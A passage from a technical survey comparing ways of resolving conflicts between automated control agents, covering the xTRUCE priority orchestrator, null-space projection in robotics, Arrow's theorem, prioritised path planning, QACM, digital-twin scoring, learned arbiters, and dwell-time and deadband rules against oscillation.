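Unlike the tolerance in the earlier example, this one applies only after the first stage has finished. Suppose xTRUCE had to choose between A, B and C, with a class for each goal and a tolerance of 1 on latency alone. The first stage would select B, whose squared shortfalls are 0, 4 and 81. The second stage could then replace B with C, which is within the tolerance on latency and better on the other goals, but only if C served the soft targets better or required less change. In the experiments, the tolerance let a single target that could be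 fully met fall short by at most 0.01 of its unit.

Xia and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the first stage finds the best possible set of shortfalls in the strict order, so reducing the shortfall of any class further would increase that of a higher one. They also prove that the second stage keeps every class within its tolerance. The proof of the first property is by contradiction. If some safe action did better, it would have a smaller shortfall in the highest class where its result differs from the procedure's. Because the action ties on every class above, it was still a candidate when the procedure minimised this class, so the procedure would have found the smaller shortfall.

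The theorem concerns the orchestrator's model of the network, so it holds in the real network only as far as the model and the measurements are accurate. It also assumes that the orchestrator finds the true minimum each time. In the mobile network that Xia and colleagues modelled, standard software can find it once the orchestrator has chosen which cells are on and which cell serves each user. For those choices, the orchestrator tries a list of candidates supplied by the operator, so it finds the best arrangement on the list, which may not be the best possible.

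### Safety with corrupted proposals

The main simulation had four cells and 20 users, three of whom were guaranteed at least 2 Mbps. Four agents managed service quality, energy, interference and load. Xia and colleagues corrupted the agents' proposals to varying degrees and compared xTRUCE with two simpler methods. *Direct execution* converted each agent's most demanding target directly into settings. *Clipping* did the same and then scaled the settings down to fit the physical limits.

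| Method | Decisions that broke a physical limit | Decisions that left a protected user below 2 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover all levels of corruption, including none. Direct execution broke a physical limit in 99 percent of decisions even when nobody had tampered with the proposals. Clipping protected the equipment but was worse for the protected users, probably because it scaled their share down along with everyone else's.

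The zeros for xTRUCE follow from its design, which treats the 2 Mbps minimum as a hard limit in every calculation. Xia and colleagues also simulated only networks in which that minimum was physically reachable. In a real network, a protected user might walk into a basement where 2 Mbps is impossible. xTRUCE would then have no safe action to choose, and it has no rule for deciding which hard limit to give up. The two rival methods didn't account for the minimum, so the comparison shows the value of enforcing it but doesn't test the ranking.

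A test on real radio equipment gave a similar result. It used one cell, four 5G devices and one protected user with a minimum of 0.5 Mbps. Every allocation from xTRUCE respected both kinds of hard limit. Direct execution kept to the physical limits in 69 percent of decisions at the lowest level of corruption and 38 percent at the highest. These figures describe the allocations the orchestrator sent, which it converted into data rates using a measurement the researchers had made once beforehand.

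### Was it the limits or the order?

The overload experiment tested the ranking. The protected users' target of 3 Mbps ranked first, the other 17 users' target rate second, and a cap of 53 watts per cell third. Xia and colleagues raised the second target from 1.5 to 24 Mbps, far more than the network could deliver. For comparison, they ran the same orchestrator with all three targets in one priority class.

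With the ranking, the protected users' shortfall stayed near zero at every level of demand, while the other users' shortfall rose to 21.7 Mbps and energy use rose to 4.1 watts above the cap. Without the ranking, the protected users' shortfall reached only about 0.1 Mbps. The other users' shortfall was at most 0.7 Mbps smaller than with the ranking, and energy use was up to 0.8 watts higher.

Most of the 21.7 Mbps shortfall was there without the ranking too, so it reflects the size of the request more than the harm done by the ranking. The ranking made only a small difference to each user. If the figures are averages per user, as their size suggests, each of the three protected users gained up to 0.1 Mbps, about 3 percent of the target, and each of the other 17 lost up to 0.7 Mbps. In total, that could mean a loss of up to 12 Mbps for a gain of up to 0.3 Mbps.

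Hard limits probably explain why the protected users did so well without a ranking. When all targets share a class and one group is 20 Mbps short, squaring makes a small improvement for that group count about 200 times as much as the same improvement for a group 0.1 Mbps short. The orchestrator should therefore have taken capacity from the protected users until a limit stopped it. The 2 Mbps minimum applied in both runs, and the orchestrator allows for the largest rise in interference that could occur before its next decision, so protected users probably receive more than the minimum when interference rises less than that. Xia and colleagues did not run a comparison without the minimum, which would show how much the ranking can do by itself.

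An operator might still want the ranking, since it guarantees the full 3 Mbps whenever the network can supply it. But if the operator mainly wants to keep important users from losing service, a well-chosen hard limit can provide most of that protection.

### When time runs out

Solving several optimisation problems takes time, and a network controller can't wait. In a normal cycle with L classes, xTRUCE solves L + 2 problems: one for each class, one for the second stage, and one for a cautious *baseline action* that uses as little power as the hard limits allow. If the full calculation misses its deadline, the orchestrator takes the first available option from this list:

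1. the result of the second stage, if it is ready and has passed a check against the hard limits
2. in cycles when the orchestrator also reconsiders which cells are on, the first-stage result for the best candidate it has finished evaluating
3. the previous action, if it still respects the hard limits
4. the baseline action

Every option on the list is safe if the baseline action exists, but not all the fallbacks follow the ranking. The previous action reflects earlier targets and traffic, and the baseline does not depend on the agents' targets.

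Xia and colleagues timed the orchestrator on simulated networks of one to six cells, with five users per cell and a deadline of one second. The median time ranged from 19 to 98 milliseconds, but the slowest cycles took much longer. The orchestrator finished both stages in every cycle with five users, in 98 percent of cycles with ten, and in 71 percent with 30.

On the radio equipment, the orchestrator had a tenth of a second for each calculation. The median calculation took 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of 540 were late and another 33 finished without a usable second-stage result. The orchestrator therefore used a fallback in about one decision in six, even though the network had only one cell and four devices. Faster computers would help, but a larger network would need more calculation. An operator who relies on the ranking should measure how often the orchestrator completes it.

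### Using only the freedom that is left

Robot engineers have worked with ranked goals since the 1980s. A robot arm often has more joints than its main task requires, so it can move in some ways without disturbing that task, such as shifting its elbow while its hand stays still. In a technique called *null-space projection*, a lower-ranked task may use only these movements.

Antonelli, Arrichiello and Chiaverini, in *Stability analysis for the Null-Space-based Behavioral control for multi-robot systems* (2008), use it to steer teams of robots. For a higher task *a* and a lower task *b*, the formula is:

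v = J_a† Λ_a e_a + N_a J_b† Λ_b e_b, where N_a = I − J_a† J_a

The result *v* is the change to make to each setting, which for a robot is a velocity. The errors e_a and e_b are the distances from each task's target, and the *gains* Λ_a and Λ_b determine how quickly the controller corrects them. The matrix J_a, called a *Jacobian*, lists how strongly each setting affects task *a*. It is like the table of ones and zeros in COMIX, but it gives the size and direction of each effect. Its *pseudoinverse* J_a† converts a desired correction into the smallest change of settings that achieves it. I is the identity matrix, and N_a removes the part of the change for task *b* that would disturb task *a*.

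The same calculation works for a pool of servers. Suppose two services have 50 servers each. The higher task is to keep the total at 100, and the lower task is to give the first service four more. By itself, the lower task would produce the change (+4, 0), which raises the total to 104. The projection turns this into (+2, −2), which keeps the total at 100. The first service is still two servers short, so the next step is (+1, −1), and the split approaches 54 and 46. If the lower task were to raise the total to 104, the projection would reduce its change to (0, 0).

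Antonelli and colleagues worked out when all tasks eventually reach their targets. Two tasks are *independent* if the rank of their combined Jacobian equals the sum of the ranks of their separate Jacobians, which means their requirements for the settings don't duplicate each other. They are *orthogonal* if J_a J_b† = 0, which means working on one has no effect on the other. The two server tasks in the first version of the example are independent but not orthogonal.

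With three or more tasks, projection can either remove a task's conflicts with each higher-priority task in turn or treat all the higher-priority tasks as one large task and remove all the conflicts at once.

| Tasks | Condition when projecting in turn | Condition when projecting together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The tasks are independent | The tasks are independent |
| Three | Two neighbours in the order are orthogonal, and the remaining tasks are independent | Each task is independent of all higher tasks combined |
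| More | No simple condition | Each task is independent of all higher tasks combined |

Projecting in turn needs stronger conditions because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. A follow-up paper, *Stability Analysis for Prioritized Closed-Loop Inverse Kinematic Algorithms for Redundant Robotic Systems* (Antonelli, 2009), added conditions on the gains. Roughly, a lower task has to correct its errors fast enough to keep up with the disturbance from the tasks above it.

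Antonelli and colleagues analysed an escort mission, in which robots surround a target. The first task centres the team on the target, the second puts every robot at the same distance from it, and the third spreads the robots evenly around the circle. The first two tasks are orthogonal and all three are independent, so the error in every task shrinks to zero if there are at least three robots and they don't start in an awkward position, such as a straight line.

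These guarantees cover goals that the system can achieve together, but not overload, where the goals compete and some shortfall is unavoidable. *Set-Based Tasks within the Singularity-Robust Multiple Task-Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework* (Moe, Antonelli and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot arm whose planned path runs through an obstacle. The arm cannot both follow the path and avoid the obstacle, so it fulfils only the task that ranks higher.

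Moe and colleagues also show why a hard limit has to rank above every goal. The controller can stop any movement that would cross a top-priority limit. When the limit ranks below another task, that task may push the system past it, and the controller can only try to reduce the damage. The three layers in xTRUCE follow the same principle. So does the controller in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026), which keeps a robot's physical limits outside the ranking and solves its tasks level by level within them.

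Some roboticists loosen the priority order. *Extended Set-based Tasks for Multi-task Execution and Prioritization* (Notomista, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2023) allows each task some slack, but limits the higher task's slack to a fixed fraction of the lower one's, such as a tenth. This lets the robot change smoothly from one order to another with less computation, but a lower task can interfere slightly with a higher one. The ratios also multiply down the list. With four conflicting tasks and a factor of ten, the last may need a thousand times as much slack as the first, which makes the calculation numerically unreliable.

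Null-space projection would be harder to apply to a network or data centre than to a robot. An engineer can calculate a robot arm's Jacobian from its geometry, but an operator has to estimate how servers or antennas affect each goal, and these effects change with the load. The system may also have few degrees of freedom. Each independent task uses up at least one, as *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) explains, and once none are left, further tasks have no influence. In the pool with two services, the total and the first service's share already determine both settings, so a third goal would change nothing.

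## What does a priority order give up compared with other rules?

A strict priority order settles every conflict between any number of agents, but the orchestrator ignores lower-ranked agents even when serving them would barely set back the higher-ranked ones. Weighted sums, thresholds and learned rules avoid this fault but have others. That every rule has some fault follows from a theorem about voting.

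### Five conditions that no rule can meet

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, carried the result over to programs built from modules that each learn to pursue a separate goal. The modules are agents in the sense used here, and an arbitrator combines their preferences into one action. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions:

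- *Universality*: the rule can handle any set of agents.
- *Unanimity*: if every agent prefers the same action, the orchestrator chooses it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between actions A and B does not depend on a third action C.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the scale on which an agent scores actions does not change the decision.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no agent prevails every time.

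With three or more actions to choose from, no rule meets all five. A small example shows where the trouble comes from:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Agent 3 | C | A | B |

A majority vote produces a cycle here, because two agents rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

Other rules fail on the same example. Because of scale invariance, the orchestrator can use only the order of an agent's preferences, not their size. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 can always override agent 3 when they agree. Both rank B above C, so the orchestrator must do the same. Wherever it then places A, one agent overrides the other two on a pair of actions. If it places A level with B or higher, A ends up above C, although only agent 1 ranks them that way. If it places A below B, it sides with agent 2 against agents 1 and 3.

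By independence, this agent will prevail on the same pair again however the agents rank the third action, and a similar argument extends its power to every other pair. The process can start with any number of agents, because unanimity guarantees that all of them together prevail. Repeating the step shrinks the group that can override the rest until only one agent is left in it.

An agent ranking gives up non-dictatorship, because the orchestrator follows the top-ranked agent and consults the next one only when the first is indifferent. It keeps the other four conditions. A ranking with a tolerance gives up independence instead, as the earlier example with actions X, Y and Z showed.

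### When a dictator is acceptable

Dictatorship is a serious fault in an election because voters have equal claims. Since programs don't, a designer may well want one of them to prevail every time. Nobody would object to a firefighter's commands at level 1 of a BACnet array always overriding the timetable.

The top-ranked agent needs a goal that it can fully achieve. If that goal is to keep response times under 100 milliseconds, many actions achieve it, and the orchestrator can use the lower-ranked goals to choose among them. If it is instead to respond as fast as possible, the lower-ranked goals matter only when two actions are equally fast, which will almost never happen. Safety goals often have a natural threshold, such as a maximum temperature, so they suit the top rank better than goals like speed or profit.

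Bhat and colleagues preferred to give the power to the arbitrator. Simpkins and Isbell describe this "benevolent dictator" as a special module that makes the final choice. Bhat and colleagues also proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, so that the arbitrator decides when each agent acts instead of comparing the agents' scores. The designer then has to make the trade-offs between the goals explicit.

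### Problems that no fixed order can solve

A fixed order can miss solutions that exist, even with the right agent on top. The clearest results come from planning paths for many robots, for example in a warehouse. In *prioritised planning*, the top-ranked robot takes its best route, and each robot after it takes the best route that avoids all the paths already planned. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) prove in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that this method fails on some solvable problems under every possible order.

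*Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives an example in which two robots have to swap places. A similar case needs only five squares. A, B and C lie in a row, and D and E branch off from C. Robot 1 starts at A, robot 2 starts at B, and each has to reach the other's starting square. Each square holds only one robot at a time, and robots cannot pass through each other.

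If robot 1 ranks first, it moves to B and stays there. Robot 2 can retreat to C but can never get past B. If robot 2 ranks first, it moves straight to A, and robot 1 has no way out except through robot 2. Yet the robots can swap in five steps:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | C |
| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | E | C |
| 4 | C | B |
| 5 | B | A |

Robot 1 reaches its destination at step 1 and then has to leave to let robot 2 through. Prioritised planning excludes this solution because a higher-ranked robot never loses time to a lower-ranked one, and here each robot has to lose time to the other.

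In other cases only one order works. Ma and colleagues describe a corridor with a side pocket in the middle. One robot has to travel the whole length, and the other has to move one square towards the first robot's starting point. If the long-distance robot ranks first, the other waits in the pocket to let it pass. If the short-distance robot ranks first, it parks in the corridor and blocks it permanently.

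Any priority order works if every robot can wait at its start and its destination without blocking anyone, because each robot can wait until all higher-ranked robots have arrived. Warehouse designers can arrange their floors this way. The resulting plan may still be slower than necessary, though only slightly in an example constructed by Ma and colleagues, where the best plan takes 48 robot-steps in total and no fixed order takes fewer than 49.

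Ma and colleagues also tested three fixed orders on random problems with 20-by-20 grids, and all three often found no solution. Ranking the robots with the shortest routes first failed most often, because those robots arrive early and then block others. When that order succeeded, its total travel time was almost as low as the best prioritised method's.

That method chooses the order as it goes. It ranks two robots only when their paths collide, tries the ranking with the lower total travel time first, and backtracks if some robot gets stuck. On the grids, it solved every problem except some with more than 70 robots and a tenth of the squares blocked. Its total travel time was at most 4 percent above the optimum, while a fixed order taken from the problem file gave times more than 5 percent above it, and often much more. The method still cannot solve the swap, because no ranking of the robots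 solves it.

The same deadlock could occur in a data centre where two full servers have to exchange their workloads, because one workload must first move somewhere else. It doesn't arise when agents disagree about a setting that the orchestrator can change at any time. A goal ranking can also avoid it if the top goal leaves slack. If robot 1 only has to arrive within five steps, the plan in the table fully meets robot 1's goal, so the orchestrator can choose it. But to find such a plan, the orchestrator has to look several steps ahead instead of judging one action at a time.

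### Adding up the scores

The most common alternative to a ranking is a weighted sum. Each agent scores every possible action, and the orchestrator chooses the action with the highest weighted total. A large gain for a low-weighted goal can then outweigh a small loss for a more important one. But the total depends on the units, as in the earlier example with milliseconds and microseconds, and agents from different suppliers are unlikely to score actions on the same scale.

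Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of reward scale with a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares. One agent learned to find food and the other to avoid a wolf, and a standard method chose each move by adding their scores. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf-avoiding agent's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written that agent. Its goal had not changed, but the rabbit's overall performance settled at a clearly lower level.

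Invented scores show how this happens:

| Move | Food agent | Wolf agent | Sum | Sum with wolf scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 0.9 | 0.4 | **1.3** | 4.9 |
| Away from the wolf | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **8.2** |

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them avoids this problem. The products are 0.36 and 0.16 at first, then 3.6 and 1.6, so the rabbit goes for the food both times. But the product depends on where each scale starts. If the food agent adds 1 to both of its scores, the products become 0.76 and 0.96, and the rabbit runs away.

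*QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) converts each measure into a *z-score* by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the rule scale invariant, because it removes both the unit and the starting point. But the rule loses independence, because adding a setting that nobody would choose can change the average and with it the decision. The conversion also inflates measures that hardly vary. If power use only ranges from 100 to 101 watts, that single watt can count as much as a tenfold change in delay.

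Simpkins and Isbell did not compare the weighted sum with a priority order. The overload experiment with xTRUCE comes closest to an equal test, and replacing the ranking with a weighted sum there made only a small difference to each user.

### Meeting as many thresholds as possible

*QACM* describes a method that looks for a setting at which as many agents as possible reach a minimum acceptable level of performance. When two agents disagree about a setting, each must predict how other values would affect its own performance measure. The orchestrator then searches the permitted range, considering both how many agents reach their minimum and how far the others fall short. The operator can give some agents' shortfalls more weight.

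Two of the invented agents that Wadud and colleagues use for their analysis show the difference from other rules. With the agents' second setting fixed at 20, their performance depends on the contested setting *p* as follows:

- agent 1: 80 × exp(−*p*²/800), with a threshold of 55
- agent 2: 100 × exp(−(*p* − 20)²/800), with a threshold of 95

| Rule | *p* | Agent 1 (needs 55) | Agent 2 (needs 95) |
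|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 ranks first | 0 | 80 | **61** |
| Agent 2 ranks first | 20 | **49** | 100 |
| Highest sum | 11.5 | 68 | **91** |
| Highest product | 10 | 71 | **88** |
| Both thresholds met | 15 | 60 | 97 |

The figures in bold miss the threshold. Any value of *p* between about 13.6 and 17.3 satisfies both agents, but ranking the agents cannot select one because neither agent would propose it. The sum and the product include these values among the options but score another value higher, because both rules give agent 1 credit for exceeding its threshold.

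A goal ranking with the same thresholds as its targets would also choose a value between 13.6 and 17.3. The two methods differ only when the orchestrator cannot meet every threshold. Suppose a latency agent needs at least 80 servers, while an energy agent needs at most 60 and a cooling agent at most 65. Running 60 servers satisfies two agents and running 80 satisfies one, so a rule that only counts thresholds would choose 60 servers even if latency is the most important goal. The weights in QACM can counteract this if the operator chooses them well.

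Wadud and colleagues report that QACM kept agents at their thresholds better than the weighted sum or the product did. This is unsurprising, since neither of those rules takes thresholds into account. Wadud and colleagues use the weighted sum to represent priority, so their comparison does not test a ranking.

*xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) compared QACM with two agent rankings under the same conditions. Apart from Adamczyk's test of his learned resolver, this is the most direct comparison between a priority order and another rule. The simulation, run 500 times, modelled a network with four base stations and 100 moving phones. An energy-saving xApp requested a transmission power of 3 dBm (about 0.002 watts), and a robustness xApp requested 50 dBm (100 watts).

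QACM delivered 90 to 100 percent more data per unit of energy than either ranking. It also had the fewest link failures, about 17 percent below the level without mitigation, and the fewest handovers, though only by about 2 percent. Prioritizing the robustness xApp gave the second-fewest link failures and handovers.

QACM therefore did better than each ranking on the goal of the agent that the ranking put first. This would be unlikely if the top agent had asked for the value that served it best, so the result probably reflects the two crude requests more than the ranking itself. QACM could search the whole range and had predictions for each value, whereas the rankings could only choose between two extremes that differed by a factor of 50,000. Choosing a middle value was not enough by itself, since resetting the power to its default of 1 watt did no better on link failures than the energy-saving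 xApp's request. A goal ranking with the same predictions would be a fairer comparison, but Wadud and colleagues did not include one.

### Trying each proposal on a copy of the network

COMIX runs each agent's proposal on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, and carries out the proposal with the best score. The agents therefore don't need to supply predictions with their proposals, but the operator has to provide the twin.

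Giannopoulos and colleagues tested the method on two xApps that both controlled the transmission power of three radio units serving 12 phones. One xApp aimed for the highest total data rate, and the other for the most data per watt. The researchers tried five ways of scoring the proposals:

- the highest total data rate
- the lowest power use
- the most data per watt
- the fewest phones below 2 Mbps
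- the fewest phones below 2 Mbps per watt

They simulated 200 runs of 100 steps for each, and compared the results with a network that simply applied whichever proposal arrived last.

All five scoring rules reduced power use. The total data rate hardly changed, except that it improved when the orchestrator selected for it directly. Under that rule, though, phones close to an antenna could raise the total while many others received too little.

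Under every scoring rule, the orchestrator chose the energy xApp's proposal most of the time. A priority order with the energy xApp on top would have made mostly the same choices without a digital twin. Giannopoulos and colleagues did not test a priority order, so their results show that choosing deliberately is better than choosing at random, but do not show that simulation improves on a priority order.

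The two rules that count phones are themselves strict priority orders, written as a single number:

score = −(number of phones below the minimum) − 1/(1 + e^(−P))

P is the total power in watts. The fraction is always less than 1, so power only breaks ties, and no saving in power can make up for one more phone below the minimum. At 2 watts the fraction is 0.88 and at 3 watts it is 0.95, so the orchestrator prefers the 2-watt proposal. But the curve flattens quickly, and in standard double-precision arithmetic the fraction rounds to exactly 1 above about 37 watts. Beyond that point, the orchestrator can no longer rank proposals by power. The three radio units could transmit up to 240 watts between them. Using P divided by a number slightly above 240 instead would preserve the order over the whole range.

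Counting failures also ignores how far each phone falls below the minimum. A phone at 1.9 Mbps and a phone at 0.1 Mbps each count as one failure, so once a phone is below the minimum, the orchestrator has no reason to stop its data rate from falling further. QACM partly avoids this problem by also measuring distances.

The test could not reveal errors in the twin, because the twin was the same software in which the xApps had trained. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) add that simulating every proposal may take too long for a controller that must act within a second. They also wonder why an operator with an accurate twin would still need trained xApps.

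### Choosing which agents run

Cinemre and colleagues resolve conflicts by deciding which agents are active, an approach similar to the scheduler that Bhat and colleagues proposed. That scheduler is a neural network that switches xApps on and off about once a second, based on how fast the phones are moving and how much data is arriving. It needs no scores, predictions or retraining from the agents, whereas some other methods require suppliers to train their xApps together or let the operator merge them into one program.

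The simulated network had four radio units and 16 phones. One xApp set the transmission power for each group of resource blocks, and the other assigned the groups to phones. Each had trained alone, on the assumption that the network divided the other resource equally. When they ran together, they delivered less data than either did alone. The loss was 5 percent with slow phones and light traffic, and 16 percent with fast phones and heavy traffic. Sometimes one xApp assigned many blocks to a phone while the other gave those blocks little power.

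How well the scheduler did depended on the options it had. In the first version, it could run either xApp or both, and a deactivated xApp's last settings stayed in force. This version did better than running both xApps all the time, but worse than running only one. The second version could also replace either xApp with an equal division of power or blocks, and it produced the best results, ahead of either xApp alone.

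Cinemre and colleagues did not test a priority order, but running one xApp alone comes close to one, because a top-ranked agent would block most of its rival's commands. The first scheduler did worse than running one xApp alone, and the second did better only after it gained a simple fallback. Adamczyk's learned resolver seems to have benefited similarly from being able to reject both agents. An operator could add such an option to a priority order by including a default setting among the proposals.

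Both xApps in the experiment aimed to deliver as much data as possible. They interfered with each other but had the same goal, so the experiment cannot show how a scheduler affects a low-ranked goal. An agent makes no progress while a scheduler has it switched off, which would matter more if no other agent served its goal.

### Learning which agent to follow

Simpkins and Isbell built an arbiter called Arbi-Q that chooses which agent to follow without using the agents' scores. It carries out the chosen agent's preferred move and receives a reward of its own. Over many attempts, it learns which choice leads to the most reward in each situation.

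In the rabbit's world, the arbiter received 1 point when the rabbit found food, half a point for each step in which it found no food but avoided the wolf, and nothing when the wolf caught it. The arbiter learned to follow the wolf agent when the wolf was near and the food agent when the wolf was far away. When the agents' rewards were on comparable scales, the arbiter did about as well as adding the scores. Its performance did not drop when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf agent's rewards by ten.

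A learned arbiter moves the problem of comparing goals from the agents to the arbiter's reward. Someone still has to decide, for example, that food is worth twice as much as a safe step, and if they choose badly, the arbiter will learn the wrong balance. But one person makes this decision in one place, and new agents can join without anyone rescaling their scores. The arbiter has to learn again when the set of agents changes, because its choices depend on what each agent would do.

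An arbiter that learns which agent to follow also needs more information than each agent does. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which gives 15,625 situations. Each agent tracks only two of the three positions, or 625 situations, but the arbiter may have to distinguish all 15,625. With two agents to choose from, its table has 31,250 entries. A single program that learned to choose among the four moves directly would need 62,500, so learning to choose between agents only halves the table.

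Arbi-Q doesn't guarantee that any goal will be met, including the most important one. If enough food made up for an occasional encounter with the wolf, the arbiter would learn to accept the encounters. A ranking with the wolf agent on top would prevent that trade, but if the wolf agent always preferred one move to the others, the rabbit would never look for food. A goal ranking could solve this with a target, such as staying at least three squares from the wolf. The rabbit would then look for food whenever it was safe, much as it does under Arbi-Q, and the designer would not have to train an arbiter. Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q only with adding the scores, so it is unknown whether Arbi-Q or a goal ranking with a target would do better.

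## Why can agents under arbitration still oscillate, and what stops them?

A priority order determines which proposal wins, but it does not guarantee that agents will stop making new ones. Two agents can keep reversing each other's changes even when their goals are compatible and the orchestrator never detects a conflict. Heo and colleagues warned in 2007 that separately designed policies can form unstable feedback loops. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues reviewed 106 papers in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) and noted that competing learning agents can end up in unstable equilibria that fixed priority rules do not resolve.

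### How old readings cause overshoot

Suppose two agents share a pool of servers. Every five seconds, the latency agent adds two servers if its latest reading shows fewer than 70, and the energy agent removes two if its latest reading shows more than 70. Neither agent acts if its reading shows exactly 70. The pool starts with 64 servers, and what happens next depends on the *loop delay*, the time from an action until its effect appears in the agents' readings.

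| Servers after | 0 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings | 64 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Readings 7 s old | 64 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 70 |
| Readings 7 s old, changes at least 8 s apart | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With current readings, the pool reaches 70 and stays there. But if readings are delayed by seven seconds, the pool also reaches 70 after 15 seconds, and five seconds later the latency agent's reading still shows 68, so it adds two more. The energy agent's reading eventually shows the surplus, and it removes too many for the same reason, so the pool swings between 68 and 72 for as long as the agents run.

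Ranking the agents does not prevent oscillation if the orchestrator compares only proposals from the same round. One agent acts when the reading is low and the other when it is high, so they never submit proposals in the same round and the orchestrator approves all of them.

The swing grows with the delay and the size of the steps. Here the latency agent makes two changes of two servers each before it measures the effect of the first, so the swing is four servers. Agents that make larger corrections when they are further from their goals can cause larger swings. With such agents, a disturbance dies out or grows depending on the *gain* of the loop, the factor by which one full round of responses multiplies the disturbance. If a change of 10 units by one agent leads the other to respond with 8, and that leads the first to respond with 4, the gain is 0.4 and the disturbance shrinks. If the gain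 is above 1, the disturbance grows until something stops it.

In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, Garnier (2026) proves a general convergence result for an orchestrator that routes work between language-model agents. The system converges to a single equilibrium if every joint update brings any two possible states closer together. When that condition fails, Garnier suggests making the routing less sensitive to differences between agents. The model doesn't include loop delay, and nobody has tested it on a running system.

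Delayed feedback can destabilize an otherwise stable system. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates populations of agents kept in check by suppressing feedback. Agents with simple fixed reactions were stable in every run when the feedback was immediate, but lost that stability completely when it was delayed. Learning agents were stable in only 46 percent of runs even without a delay.

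Cautious agents overshoot less. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) analyses a rule by Fischer and Vöcking for computers that choose between network paths using old measurements. When another path appears faster, a computer switches to it only with a certain probability, which rises with the apparent advantage. If the probabilities are low enough, traffic approaches a balance without overshooting. But a computer that switches at once gets the better path sooner, so selfish users have a reason to break the rule, whereas an orchestrator can impose caution on every agent.

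### Dwell time and deadband

A *dwell time* is the minimum time between changes to the same variable. In the last row of the table, the orchestrator enforces a dwell time of eight seconds. Since this is longer than the loop delay, each change is based on a reading that already reflects the previous change. The pool takes ten seconds longer to reach 70, but it stays there.

The idea comes from the theory of *switched systems*, which change between several control rules, or regimes. Even if each regime is stable by itself, switching between them at the wrong moments can still make the system unstable. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse proved that a system with stable regimes remains stable if it switches slowly enough on average.

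Their argument uses a number for each regime that measures how far the system is from its target. While a regime is running, its number shrinks at some rate γ. A switch brings in another regime's number, which may be larger by a factor of up to μ. The system recovers from the switch before the next one if

dwell time > ln(μ) / γ.

If the number halves every two seconds and a switch can make it eight times larger, recovery takes three halvings, or six seconds, so the dwell time must be longer than that. Hespanha and Morse allow occasional quick switches as long as any period of length *T* contains at most N₀ + *T*/τ switches, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for short bursts.

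Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, account for loop delay. A delay *d* lowers the rate of recovery from γ to γ − β*d*, where β is the system's sensitivity to delay, so the required dwell time becomes ln(μ)/(γ − β*d*). If the delay in the example lengthened each halving from two seconds to four, the dwell time would have to exceed twelve seconds. Once β*d* reaches γ, the formula gives no safe dwell time. In a simulation with two stable regimes and no delay, the formula gave a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds, and the system became stable at about 1.2 seconds. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, also require an upper bound on the delays and a lower bound on the average dwell time.

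The quantities in this condition may belong to different agents. One agent might control how fast settings adapt, and another how often the system switches. Eslami and Yu point out that no single agent can then check whether the whole system is stable. They see this as a reason for a shared limit or a supervising component, though their own analysis covers only one agent.

A *deadband* is the size below which the orchestrator ignores a proposed change. It stops agents from repeatedly making small corrections in response to measurement noise, but it can also leave the system slightly off the best setting. A related rule, *hysteresis*, allows a switch only when the alternative is better by some margin. Suppose a score has to rise from −*h* to +*h* to trigger one switch and fall back to −*h* to trigger the next. If the score changes by at most *M* per second, switches are at least 2*h*/*M* seconds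 apart, so the margin enforces a minimum dwell time without a timer.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the hysteresis rule of Hespanha and Morse to software agents. For eight regimes and a margin of 10 percent, it gives an average dwell time of about 12 seconds. It also states that the theorem's assumptions are unproven for such agents. The most important assumption is that each regime is stable by itself. If an agent's own behaviour is unstable, making it wait between actions does not stabilise it.

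### Will the changes ever end?

A dwell time between changes slows a conflict but does not necessarily end it. If a latency agent aims for at least 80 servers and an energy agent aims for at most 60, they can alternate between adding and removing two servers indefinitely, even with a dwell time of eight seconds, and each change improves the result for the agent that made it.

In game theory, a game has the *finite improvement property* if every sequence of moves in which each move improves the result of the player making it eventually ends. This rules out endless oscillation between such moves. Potential games, which Monderer and Shapley described in 1996, have this property because a single number, the *potential*, rises whenever a player improves its own result, and it cannot rise forever when the number of states is finite.

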